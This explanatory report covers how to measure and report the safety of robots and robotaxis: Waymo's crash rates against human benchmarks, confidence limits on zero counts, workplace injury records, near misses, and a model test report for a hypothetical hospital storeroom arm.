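| City | Miles (millions) | Human benchmark per million miles | Expected at the human rate | Chance of seeing none | 95% upper limit per million miles |
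|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 51.8 | 0.15 | 7.8 | 0.04% | 0.058 |
| Austin | 15.8 | 0.17 | 2.7 | 7% | 0.19 |
| Atlanta | 5.4 | 0.23 | 1.2 | 29% | 0.56 |

In Los Angeles, luck is a very poor explanation for the count of zero. The upper limit on Waymo's serious-crash rate there is 39% of the human benchmark, so the data support a reduction of at least 61% if the benchmark is right. In Austin, the limit is slightly above the benchmark. In Atlanta, it is more than twice the benchmark, so a fleet that crashed at twice the human rate would still have had a reasonable chance of recording no serious crashes. Waymo would need about 13 million miles in Atlanta without a serious crash before the limit fell below the benchmark.

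Three months later, the zeros and the −100% were unchanged, but more miles had made the evidence stronger. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 67.1 million miles in Los Angeles, 21.1 million in Austin and 8.6 million in Atlanta. The upper limits fell to 0.045, 0.14 and 0.35 per million miles. Austin's was now below its benchmark of 0.17, while Atlanta's was still above its slightly revised benchmark of 0.22. Austin's result was still borderline, because the upper end of a two-sided 95% interval would be 0.175, slightly above the benchmark.

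Combining the cities gives a much more certain result. Waymo's figures through March imply 3 crashes with serious injuries across all five areas combined, compared with about 50 expected at the human rate. With 3 crashes in 220.6 million miles, the upper limit on the crash rate is 0.035 per million miles, less than a sixth of the combined benchmark of 0.23. Someone in Atlanta could take some reassurance from this if the vehicles drive there much as they do elsewhere.

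People may also have been hurt even when the count of serious injuries is zero. Waymo's published rates through March correspond to 47 crashes with some reported injury in Los Angeles, 11 in Austin and 5 in Atlanta. These more frequent outcomes are often better evidence than the zeros. At the rate for human drivers, Atlanta would have had about 35 crashes with an injury instead of 5, and about 16 with an airbag deployment instead of 1. Both differences are far too large to be due to chance, although they don't directly measure the risk of a serious injury.

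The zero counts are also provisional. When Waymo first reports an alleged serious injury or death to NHTSA, it requests the police report and counts the crash as serious only if the police recorded it that way. Until the police report arrives, the crash's status is "unknown". The Los Angeles count may soon rise above zero. The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* reproduces a federal report about a night-time crash there in September 2026. An SUV travelling at high speed crossed an intersection, drove against the traffic and hit a Waymo vehicle that was slowing down for it. The SUV's driver was taken to hospital with alleged serious injuries.

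If the police report confirms this, Waymo's −100% in Los Angeles will become roughly −90%. The upper limit will be about 0.07 per million miles, even without counting any miles after June. That is still less than half the benchmark, so one crash would change the headline figure much more than the conclusion.

### Building the human benchmark

Waymo's researchers start with police crash records and estimates of the miles people drive in the same counties. They keep only passenger vehicles on the types of road that Waymo's data cover, which leaves out freeways. They give more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most, because crash rates are usually higher in dense areas. The company says it designed the comparison to follow RAVE, a published checklist for such studies.

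Two crash rates can be compared only if they count the same thing. In 2022, US vehicles drove 3.2 trillion miles, and police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles. That is 1.9 crashes, or 3.3 crashed vehicles, per million miles. A robotaxi company counts each of its own vehicles that crashes, so the right comparison is 3.3. Using 1.9 would overstate the robotaxis' crash rate relative to the national one by a factor of about 1.8.

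People also don't report every crash to the police. NHTSA estimates that about 32% of injury crashes go unreported, so Waymo divides the police-reported rate of crashes with any injury by 0.68, which raises it by 47%. In Los Angeles through March 2026, Waymo had 62% fewer injury crashes than the corrected benchmark and 45% fewer than the uncorrected one. The correction relies on a national estimate, and reporting may vary from city to city. Waymo makes no correction for serious injuries or airbag deployments, which probably makes human drivers look slightly safer than they are.

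The serious-injury counts for Waymo and human drivers have a subtler mismatch. A human crash enters the benchmark if the police recorded a serious injury. A Waymo crash must also have been reported by Waymo as involving an alleged serious injury or death, because the company requests the police report only in those cases. If Waymo's first report described an injury as moderate and the police called it serious, the crash could be missing from Waymo's count. That count includes only 3 serious crashes, so a few missing cases would matter, although it would take many to close the gap with human drivers.

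The benchmark is an average over all drivers, including drunk, tired and distracted ones. That is the right comparison for a city that wants to know how robotaxis change the number of injuries on its streets, but it is less useful to a passenger choosing between a robotaxi and a sober, experienced taxi driver. The mileage estimates are yearly averages, so the benchmark also doesn't adjust for the time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night.

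Benchmarks can change between releases too. San Francisco's benchmark fell from 0.44 serious crashes per million miles in the March data to 0.39 in the June data. Since the weights depend on where Waymo drives, the benchmark can shift when the service expands, even if human drivers crash as often as before. A report should therefore give the benchmark and its version alongside the percentage. The choice of outcomes can also change. Waymo refocused the site on the most severe outcomes in June 2025, according to its release notes (Waymo, 2025).

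The confidence intervals account only for random variation in the crash counts, not for any of these problems. A reader can also calculate how much too high the benchmark would have to be for the interval's upper limit to reach the true human rate. The answer is 2.6 times for the March data from Los Angeles and about 1.2 times for the June data from Austin.

ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than human drivers* describes an independent study that is a useful check on the company's method. Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research group funded by insurers, reviewed 736 crash reports for automated vehicles from 2021 to 2024. They judged that only 22% of the crashes would have been reported to the police if a human had been driving. Comparing all 736 with police records would have made the automated vehicles' crash rate look about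 four and a half times as high as a comparison using only that 22%.

Of the remaining crashes, 64 involved Waymo's driverless vehicles, over about 50 million miles. Jacobs gives the rates in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. Jacobs points out that half of Waymo's crashes were on streets with speed limits under 25 miles an hour, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes, and crashes in slower traffic are generally less severe.

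The size of the reduction depends on how severe a crash must be to count. In San Francisco, the IIHS researchers found that Waymo vehicles had 35% fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers, while Waymo's own data show about 90% fewer crashes with injuries. The figures cover different periods and use different methods, but both could be right, since a vehicle may avoid most injuries and still have many minor collisions. The researchers couldn't calculate a rate for any other company because only Waymo had provided its mileage.

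### Injury records for other robots

For most robots, nobody publishes the hours of operation. Researchers have instead searched official records of workplace injuries for cases that mention a robot. Three such searches in the United States produced very different numbers.

*Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (Sanders, Sener and Chen, 2024) counted 77 robot-related accidents in the severe injury reports that employers send to OSHA, the federal workplace safety agency. Employers must report within 24 hours if a worker is admitted to hospital, has an amputation or loses an eye. *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) found 41 deaths through a keyword search of a national census of deaths at work. A third study counted 1,076 robot-related claims in Ohio for workers' compensation, which covers injured workers' medical costs and lost pay.

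| Record | Period | Count | Average per year | Harm needed to enter the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal severe injury reports | 2015–2022 | 77 accidents | 10 | Hospital admission, amputation or loss of an eye |
| Ohio compensation claims | 2001–2020 | 1,076 claims | 54 | An injury that leads to a claim |
| Census of deaths at work | 1992–2017 | 41 deaths | 1.6 | Death |

Ohio alone had more than five times as many claims a year as there were severe accidents in the federal records. The two sources cover different injuries, so the gap doesn't mean that Ohio's robots are unusually dangerous. A cut that needs stitches can lead to a claim but doesn't meet the federal threshold. Workers also have a financial reason to file a claim, while an employer who reports a severe injury risks an inspection. The federal reports also leave out most accidents in the more than 20 states that run their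 own workplace safety programmes.

The units differ too. The 77 accidents injured 93 people, whereas each claim usually concerns one person. The periods overlap only partly, and the number of robots in use grew over those years. Adding the three counts would make no sense, partly because some accidents may appear in more than one record.

All three searches also work only if someone mentioned the robot. If a supervisor wrote that a machine crushed a worker's hand, a search for "robot" would miss the case. A search can also pick up cases where a robot was only nearby, so the researchers have to read the descriptions to decide which cases count.

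The counts are still useful for learning how people get hurt. Stationary robots caused 54 of the 77 severe accidents, and most of the injuries were finger amputations and fractures of the head and torso. Mobile robots caused the other 23, which mostly involved fractures of the legs and feet. Because the storeroom arm is also a vehicle, its developers could use both injury patterns to decide which contacts to test. But they couldn't conclude that stationary robots are more dangerous, because factories have had many more of them.

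Calculating an incident rate would require the number of hours people spent near working robots. Dividing incidents by the number of installed robots would be a poor substitute, because a robot behind a locked fence creates much less exposure than one that shares an aisle with staff.

### Humanoid robots in the news

New kinds of robot may not appear in official records, so some counts rely on news reports. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which finds events in news articles. It distinguishes incidents, in which harm occurred, from hazards, in which harm could have occurred.

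Humanoid robots show the limits of counting physical incidents. In February 2025, a video from a festival in China showed a humanoid made by Unitree lurching towards spectators behind a barrier before security staff pulled it back. In May 2025, another widely shared video showed a Unitree humanoid thrashing its arms and legs while it hung from a small crane, with people standing close by. Neither video appears to show a serious injury. Both events became news because somebody filmed them and the footage was alarming.

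In a third case, a former head of product safety at the US company Figure AI sued it in November 2025, alleging that one of its humanoids had malfunctioned and cut a gash about 6 millimetres deep in a steel refrigerator door. The company disputed the lawsuit. If the allegation is true, a potentially dangerous event inside the company became public only because of an employment dispute.

News-based counts miss incidents that no camera recorded, no lawsuit followed and no witness described to a reporter. Local reporters treat a crushed finger at a parts supplier as an ordinary accident, while a humanoid that falls over on stage may appear in hundreds of articles. The count can also rise because journalists have become more interested in robots, even if the robots haven't changed. News articles almost never include how many hours similar robots ran without trouble.

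Such a monitor is more useful for learning what can go wrong than how often it does, because a failure rate can't be estimated from videos alone, however many there are. A single video of a suspended robot thrashing is still enough reason for a developer to test what its own robot does when its feet leave the ground.

### Incidents without faults, and faults without incidents

A physical incident is an outcome that can have different causes. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) reviewed 78 crashes of driverless Waymo vehicles between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, and in 24 of those the Waymo was waiting at a stop sign or traffic light. In another 12, a vehicle hit a stopped Waymo from a different direction. One driver appears to have deliberately rammed a Waymo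 twice.

A recorded death doesn't necessarily involve a mistake by the robot. *Data* (2026), a newspaper article about Waymo's record in Phoenix, describes a federal report from September 2025. A motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo vehicle and fell into the road, where an oncoming car struck and killed the rider.

Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, which avoids two problems with counting only the crashes that the robot caused. Fault is a legal question that can take years to settle, and the company would often be judging itself. A robot can also provoke collisions that get blamed on others, for example by braking harder than people expect.

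Its data on rear-end crashes show why this matters. Through June 2026, Waymo's vehicles were in 88 front-to-rear crashes with a reported injury, 48% fewer than the 169 expected at the human rate. The reduction for crashes at intersections was 96%. An ordinary rear-end crash has one vehicle in front and one behind, so human drivers would have been in front in roughly half of the 169. If Waymo's vehicles were in front in nearly all of their 88, as the review of 78 crashes suggests, other drivers hit them from behind about as often as they hit human-driven cars. Nearly all of the reduction in rear-end crashes would then come from Waymo's vehicles rarely hitting the vehicle ahead.

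A robot's mistake can also cause a crash that isn't counted in its crash rate because nothing touched the robot. In October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo vehicle onto a freeway near San Francisco that it wasn't qualified to use, where it stopped in the right-hand lane. Two minutes later, an SUV steered around it and collided with a pickup truck. Neither vehicle touched the Waymo, but the truck broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Two people in the truck complained of back pain.

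Waymo reported the crash to NHTSA because the federal definition includes vehicles that contribute to a collision between others. The company's comparison with human drivers leaves out freeway crashes and crashes in which its own vehicle made no contact. Waymo explains that police records don't list vehicles that made no contact either, so counting them only for robotaxis would be unfair. That is reasonable, but the comparison is still biased unless robotaxis and human drivers cause such crashes equally often. A vehicle that tends to stop in odd places may well cause more of them. A report could list these crashes separately, without a benchmark.

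Many faults cause no crash. In July 2026, NHTSA wrote to developers of driverless vehicles about what it called a clear pattern of interference with emergency services. Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026) reports that the agency had documented vehicles driving into active emergency scenes, blocking ambulances and failing to respond to flares or traffic cones. The crash-reporting order doesn't require a report if such a vehicle touches nothing and contributes to no collision. Someone could die because a vehicle delayed an ambulance, and the vehicle's crash rate would stay the same.

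The storeroom arm could have the same kind of fault. If it often stops across the doorway, it delays nurses without directly hurting anyone, and its incident count stays at zero. A hospital would want to know how often this happens and how long the doorway stays blocked.

### Near misses

A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but didn't. Near misses are usually much more frequent than injuries, so a short test can reveal them. The storeroom arm with the loose gripper injured somebody once in 200 hours on average. If one in 20 of the boxes it dropped injured somebody, it dropped a box every 10 hours on average. In a 40-hour test, it would have an 82% chance of injuring nobody but only a 2% chance of dropping nothing. A developer who logged every dropped box would almost certainly discover the fault.

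Near misses can also help show whether a repair worked, although the numbers may still be small. If the arm dropped four boxes in the 40 hours before a repair and none in the 40 hours after it, that would be encouraging, but there would be a 1 in 16 chance of all four drops happening before the repair even if it had no effect. Another 40 hours without a drop would reduce that chance to 1 in 81, making the result more convincing.

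Estimating an injury rate from near misses requires knowing how often such events cause harm, and that may change. If staff began sorting supplies under the arm, a dropped box would hit somebody more often than one time in 20, and the old ratio would underestimate the danger. If the developers made the arm slower and let it work closer to people, it might pass within 50 centimetres of them more often while hurting nobody, and the old ratio would then overestimate the danger.

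Near misses need written definitions as much as incidents do. Two developers may disagree about whether an arm "came too close", but they can count the same events if a near miss is defined as a moving arm coming within 50 centimetres of a person at more than 25 centimetres a second. Automatic logging makes the count depend less on people's willingness to report, but it covers only what the sensors can detect, so a near miss goes unlogged if the camera doesn't detect the person. Staff reports can fill some of these gaps, provided that managers don't punish people for reporting or reward teams for low totals.

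Several commenters on the US order wanted the federal reports to cover more types of event. NHTSA declined to require reports of near misses, because they would add to the companies' work and the agency wants to concentrate on the reports that have helped its investigations most. It can still ask for more information when it investigates a company. A developer testing a single robot has less reason to leave out near misses, because it already has the logs and the number of events is manageable.

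Measuring severity can serve a similar purpose when contact occurs. Waymo estimates that no vehicle's speed changed by as much as 1 mile an hour in 41% of its reported collisions through June 2026, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. It adds that there is no reliable figure for human drivers to compare this with. The storeroom arm's developers could record the peak force of every contact, including the bump to the nurse's elbow. A reader who disagreed with their threshold for an incident could then apply a different one to the same log.

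## Writing and auditing a report that keeps the numbers apart

Work on a good report starts before the first trial, because developers can't fairly choose a failure definition once they know which contacts occurred. They can still add a missing confidence interval the day before they publish.

### Before the first trial

The report's author first writes down the question the test should answer. *RAVE Checklist* (Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues, 2024) gives recommendations for studies that compare the crash rates of automated vehicles and human drivers. It describes the question of whether a system is safer than human drivers as too broad. A better question is whether a particular driverless system has fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers in the same area. For the storeroom arm, the question could be how often version 2.4 of its policy collides while carrying out simulated orders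 from this hospital.

The definitions come next. Kress-Gazit and colleagues recommend that the behaviour's designer write the success criteria and someone else score the trials, because this makes gaps in the wording easier to notice. For the ice-pouring robot, for example, the criteria should state whether the cup must end up standing on the table.

Safety failures need to be defined separately from task failures. In a sample report that Kress-Gazit and colleagues offer as a model, two policies put an energy bar on a tray in 13 and 14 of 20 trials. The report states that collisions with other items didn't count as failures, but it doesn't give a collision count, so a reader can't tell how often either policy hit other items.

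The author then sets the stopping rule, which includes the number of trials, or the points at which the developers will check the results, and what happens if the simulator crashes or the robot has a collision. In *HolidayFactory 1.0*, the developers fix each job's start, completion and failure conditions, and the rules for ending and reporting a run, before they run any policy. Sending a dated copy of such a plan to the customer would let readers check that nobody changed it later.

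Finally, the developers freeze the software and record the versions of the policy, the predictor and the simulator.

### During the test

The developers keep one log entry per trial. In it they record the scene, the random seed, the software version, whether the robot reached the goal, any safety failure, any human help and why the trial ended. They also record the smallest distance to a person and the highest contact force.

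The log of a real robot's trials also needs to include the starting conditions. Kress-Gazit and colleagues overlay a reference image on the camera view to put objects back in the same place. One of their policies had folded a shirt in 13 of 20 trials. After somebody reorganised the laboratory, the policy failed all 8 trials from the same starting positions. If its success rate had still been 65%, the chance of 8 failures in a row would have been about 1 in 4,400. Because the starting positions had not changed, the researchers could suspect a change in the surroundings.

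When developers compare two versions, they should alternate them in one session and not tell the evaluator which one is running.

### The storeroom arm's report

With some invented details added, the storeroom arm's results could look like this.

| | Safety failures | Prediction coverage | Task completion | Physical incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result | 0 of 1,000 trials | 4,750 of 5,000 predictions (95.0%) | 870 of 1,000 trials (87.0%) | 0 in 40 operating hours |
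| 95% limit or interval | At most 0.30% | 93.7–96.3% | 84.8–88.9% | At most 0.075 an hour (one per 13 hours) |
| Event counted | Contact with a person, or with a shelf or wall above 20 newtons | The person is inside the predicted floor region one second later | The item arrives within the time limit | Contact with a person, an injury or damage |
| Source | Simulator | Recordings of 250 walks by staff, without the arm | Same simulated trials | Real arm in the storeroom |
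| Software | Policy 2.4 | Predictor 1.6 | Policy 2.4 | Policy 2.4, predictor 1.6 |
| Main assumption | Independent trials | Independent walks | Independent trials | Constant incident rate |

Some facts don't fit in the table, so the report adds them as notes:

- The developers fixed the number of trials at 1,000 in advance. They drew the orders at random from a month of hospital records and used a new random seed for each.
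- In 104 of the 130 undelivered orders, the arm ran out of time while waiting for somebody to move. In the other 26, it failed to grip the item.
- Version 2.3 collided in 2 of 400 trials, after which the developers changed its braking and started again with version 2.4.
- A supervisor watched the real arm for all 40 hours and never guided or stopped it.

The note on version 2.3 matters because a cautious reader may treat version 2.4 as the better of two attempts. Correcting for that choice raises the limit from 0.30% to 0.37%.

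The interval for prediction coverage comes from resampling whole walks, because predictions from the same walk aren't independent.

The report gives the incident limit first as a rate per hour, as Scanlon and colleagues recommend. Hours per incident can mislead a reader who is comparing two robots. For example, adding 10 hours between incidents prevents 100 incidents in a 2,000-hour year if the robot started at one every 10 hours, but only about 2 if it started at one every 100 hours.

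Each result supports some sentences and not others.

| Result | Supported | Not supported |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 1,000 trials | "On simulated orders like these, version 2.4 collides in at most 0.30% of trials, at 95% confidence." | "The arm doesn't hit people." |
| 95% coverage | "In recordings made without the arm, staff were inside the region predicted one second ahead in 95% of cases." | "The arm is 95% safe." |
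| 870 of 1,000 trials | "In simulation, the arm delivers about 85–89% of orders on time." | "The arm will deliver 87% of orders in your hospital." |
| 0 in 40 hours | "The arm touched nobody in 40 hours, which is compatible with up to one incident every 13 hours." | "Real-world testing confirmed that the arm is safe." |

A buyer may also want to know how likely a robot is to get through a shift without failing a job. *HolidayFactory 1.0* gives the example of a robot that completes 95% of its jobs, which has only a 36% chance of completing 20 in a row if the jobs are independent. The storeroom arm completes 87%, so under the same assumption its chance is 6%.

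### Questions for a reader

Most readers see only a press release or an abstract. If it mentions "zero collisions" or "95% safe", they can look for answers to the following questions, starting with what the denominator is.

| Question | Conclusion if the answer is missing |
|---|---|
| How many trials, hours or miles does the count cover? | Nobody can calculate a limit on the rate. |
| Which events count, and how do the developers detect them? | Zero may mean that the threshold was high or that nobody noticed. |
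| Did the test use a simulator, recordings or a real robot? | Don't apply the result to a real robot. |
| How many different scenes, routes or people did it include? | The calculated limit is a best case. |
| Did the developers fix the length of the test in advance, and how many versions did they try? | The published result may be the luckiest of several. |
| How many tasks did the robot finish? | It may have avoided collisions by standing still. |
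| What is the 95% a percentage of? | It may have nothing to do with harm. |
| Did a person help or stop the robot? | The robot may do worse on its own. |
| Which software version did the developers test? | It may not be the one on sale. |

A missing answer isn't evidence that the robot is dangerous, but the reader shouldn't assume a favourable one. If a press release gives only the number of trials, the reader can divide 3 by that number to get the lowest upper limit on the failure rate that the data could support.

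Suppose the storeroom arm's press release claimed "zero collisions in extensive testing". A correct version would be: "Version 2.4 had no collisions in 1,000 independent simulated orders, so its collision rate in that simulation is at most 0.30%, at 95% confidence. The real arm touched nobody in 40 hours, but that test was too short to rule out an incident every 13 hours."

An abstract that claimed "95% safety around people" would be harder to correct, because the figure could be prediction coverage, the share of trials without a collision, or a confidence level. If it came from the arm's predictor, the abstract could read: "In 95% of 5,000 predictions, the person was inside the region predicted one second ahead. We did not measure how often misses lead to contact."

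Real data can produce equally misleading claims. In its data through March 2026, Waymo lists a −100% difference in serious-injury crashes for Atlanta. It had left Atlanta out of the comparison in its previous release, explaining that the mileage was too low for statistically significant results. It would be better to write: "Waymo's vehicles had no serious-injury crashes in 5.4 million miles in Atlanta. Human drivers would have had about 1.2, so the difference could be due to chance."

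### What existing guidance covers

Kress-Gazit and colleagues wrote their recommendations for researchers who test learned policies, mostly on real robots, while Scanlon and colleagues wrote theirs for people who study crashes on public roads. A report that follows either set will still have gaps.

| Item | Kress-Gazit and colleagues | Scanlon and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Trials or exposure | Number of trials in each condition | Crashes per unit of exposure, recommended |
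| Uncertainty | Intervals or a Bayesian analysis | Required |
| Safety failures | Collisions as one possible item on a scoring sheet | Crashes are the main subject |
| Human supervision | Not covered | Required to state whether a supervisor was present |
| Timing | Whether the evaluators ran the policies in one session or on different days | Date range required |
| Software version | Not covered | Naming the system recommended, version not mentioned |
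| Stopping rule | Not covered | Not covered |

Kress-Gazit and colleagues show why percentages should be reported with counts. Two of their pancake policies succeeded in 15 of 18 trials and 11 of 17. Starting from a uniform prior, they calculate an 11% probability that the second policy is better. With the same percentages from ten times as many trials, that probability would be close to zero. However, they give no upper limit on the collision rate for the two policies that never collided. At 95% confidence, that limit would be 15.3% for the policy with 18 trials and 12.2% for the one with 23.

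They also ask for a description of how the robot failed. The two energy-bar policies had almost the same completion rate, but one mostly failed to grip the bar or dropped it too early, while the other always picked it up but didn't put it on the tray. In a hospital, dropping a heavy box is a different problem from putting it on the wrong shelf.

Researchers have been slow to follow this advice. *PhAIL* (2026) surveys 13 papers from 2023 to 2025 on robots controlled by vision-language-action models, which turn images and instructions into movements. The papers typically used 10 to 20 trials per condition, and none gave confidence intervals. The survey lists one counter-example, a study with 50 real and 200 simulated trials per condition and a full statistical analysis. In Abuelsamen's survey of multi-fingered hands, 98 of 113 papers give a success criterion, but no two give the same one.

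Some newer papers do better. *HAF-VLA* (2026) reports a Wilson interval for every success rate and warns that the intervals are wide. With 10 trials per task, 3 successes give an interval of 11% to 60%, and 0 successes give 0% to 28%. These intervals overlap, so readers can see that the difference may be luck.

The RAVE checklist has 15 recommendations, divided into items that are required, recommended or general guidance. "Required" means only that researchers should do something if it applies or if the data allow it. Limiting the conclusions to what the study design can support is only recommended, which is surprising for such a basic rule.

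Employees of Waymo and of Cruise, another robotaxi developer, helped write the checklist alongside insurers and academics, so these companies had a say in how their own vehicles are judged. However, it instructs researchers to underestimate the automated system's safety when they can't remove a bias. It also includes warnings about biases against the companies. For example, a robotaxi may need towing after a minor crash because of a damaged sensor, so counting towed vehicles can make robotaxis look worse than human drivers.

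The missing software version matters for large fleets because a combined crash rate can hide a change for the worse. Waymo combines its driverless miles across software and hardware versions, since smaller groups would give less certain results. This is a fair way to describe the service's overall record. But if a new version drove 20 million of a fleet's 200 million miles and crashed twice as often per mile as the old one, the combined crash rate would rise by only 10%. Waymo assesses each new release separately before using it. Publishing the miles driven by each version would help outsiders check for such a change.

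The *RAVE Checklist* appeared in a journal in 2025, and Waymo says it is being developed into an international standard. The matching project is ISO's *Road vehicles — Retrospective safety performance assessment for Automated Driving Systems*. ISO registered the project in January 2026 and dates its current working-draft stage to 18 June 2026, so the contents may still change. It will be a technical specification, which has a lower status than a full ISO standard.

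The draft excludes simulation, near misses and predictions of future safety, so even if the storeroom arm were a car, the draft would apply only to its physical incidents. For comparisons based on such incidents, *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) ranks studies that account for exposure above regulatory monitoring and incident reports.

### The cost of full reporting

Many researchers object that they don't have enough robot time for reports like this. *HolidayFactory 1.0* points out that real trials take up hardware and staff, that somebody has to reset the scene each time, and that failures can damage the robot. *HABIT* (2026), which studies robots that work around people, uses 20 trials for each combination of task, model and condition and gives no intervals. It explains that formally estimating the variance is impractical because of the physical resources more trials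 would need.

Researchers can calculate a binomial interval in a spreadsheet from the number of successes and the number of trials, without running more trials. A small sample is a reason to include the interval, since readers are more likely to overestimate what 20 trials can show. *NoTVLA* (2025) leaves intervals out of its tables to keep them compact, which is less of a problem because it gives the number of trials, so readers can calculate the intervals themselves.

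*HABIT* has a better argument about its test design. Its researchers chose their starting configurations to cover the task systematically instead of drawing them at random, so the trials don't all have the same failure probability. This doesn't invalidate the usual limit. If independent trials have failure probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ with average *p̄*, then

(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ) ≤ (1 − p̄)ⁿ

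If the failure probability varies between trials, a test without failures is at most as likely as it would be if every trial had the average failure probability. After 20 trials with no failures, the 95% upper limit of 13.9% therefore still holds for the average failure probability over the chosen configurations, but it doesn't cover other configurations.

Most of the other reporting steps also take little effort. Software can log the version and the random seed automatically. Kress-Gazit and colleagues acknowledge that filling in a detailed scoring sheet takes extra work, but somebody has to watch a real robot during the test anyway. Blind comparisons are harder for a small laboratory because they need a second person.

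Strong claims require many hours of robot time. Gao and colleagues calculate that distinguishing a success rate of 60% from one of 70% takes about 356 trials per policy. If each trial takes three minutes, including the reset, testing two policies would take about 36 hours. At the same pace, showing that a collision rate is at most 0.1% would take 150 hours of trials without a collision. Checking the results at planned points can shorten a comparison, by up to a third in the tests Gao and colleagues describe.

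Researchers who can run only 20 trials can still publish the results with the interval and make a weaker claim. A manufacturer that wants to put the robot next to hospital staff has less excuse for skipping those hours of testing, because the staff would then be exposed to a risk that nobody has measured.
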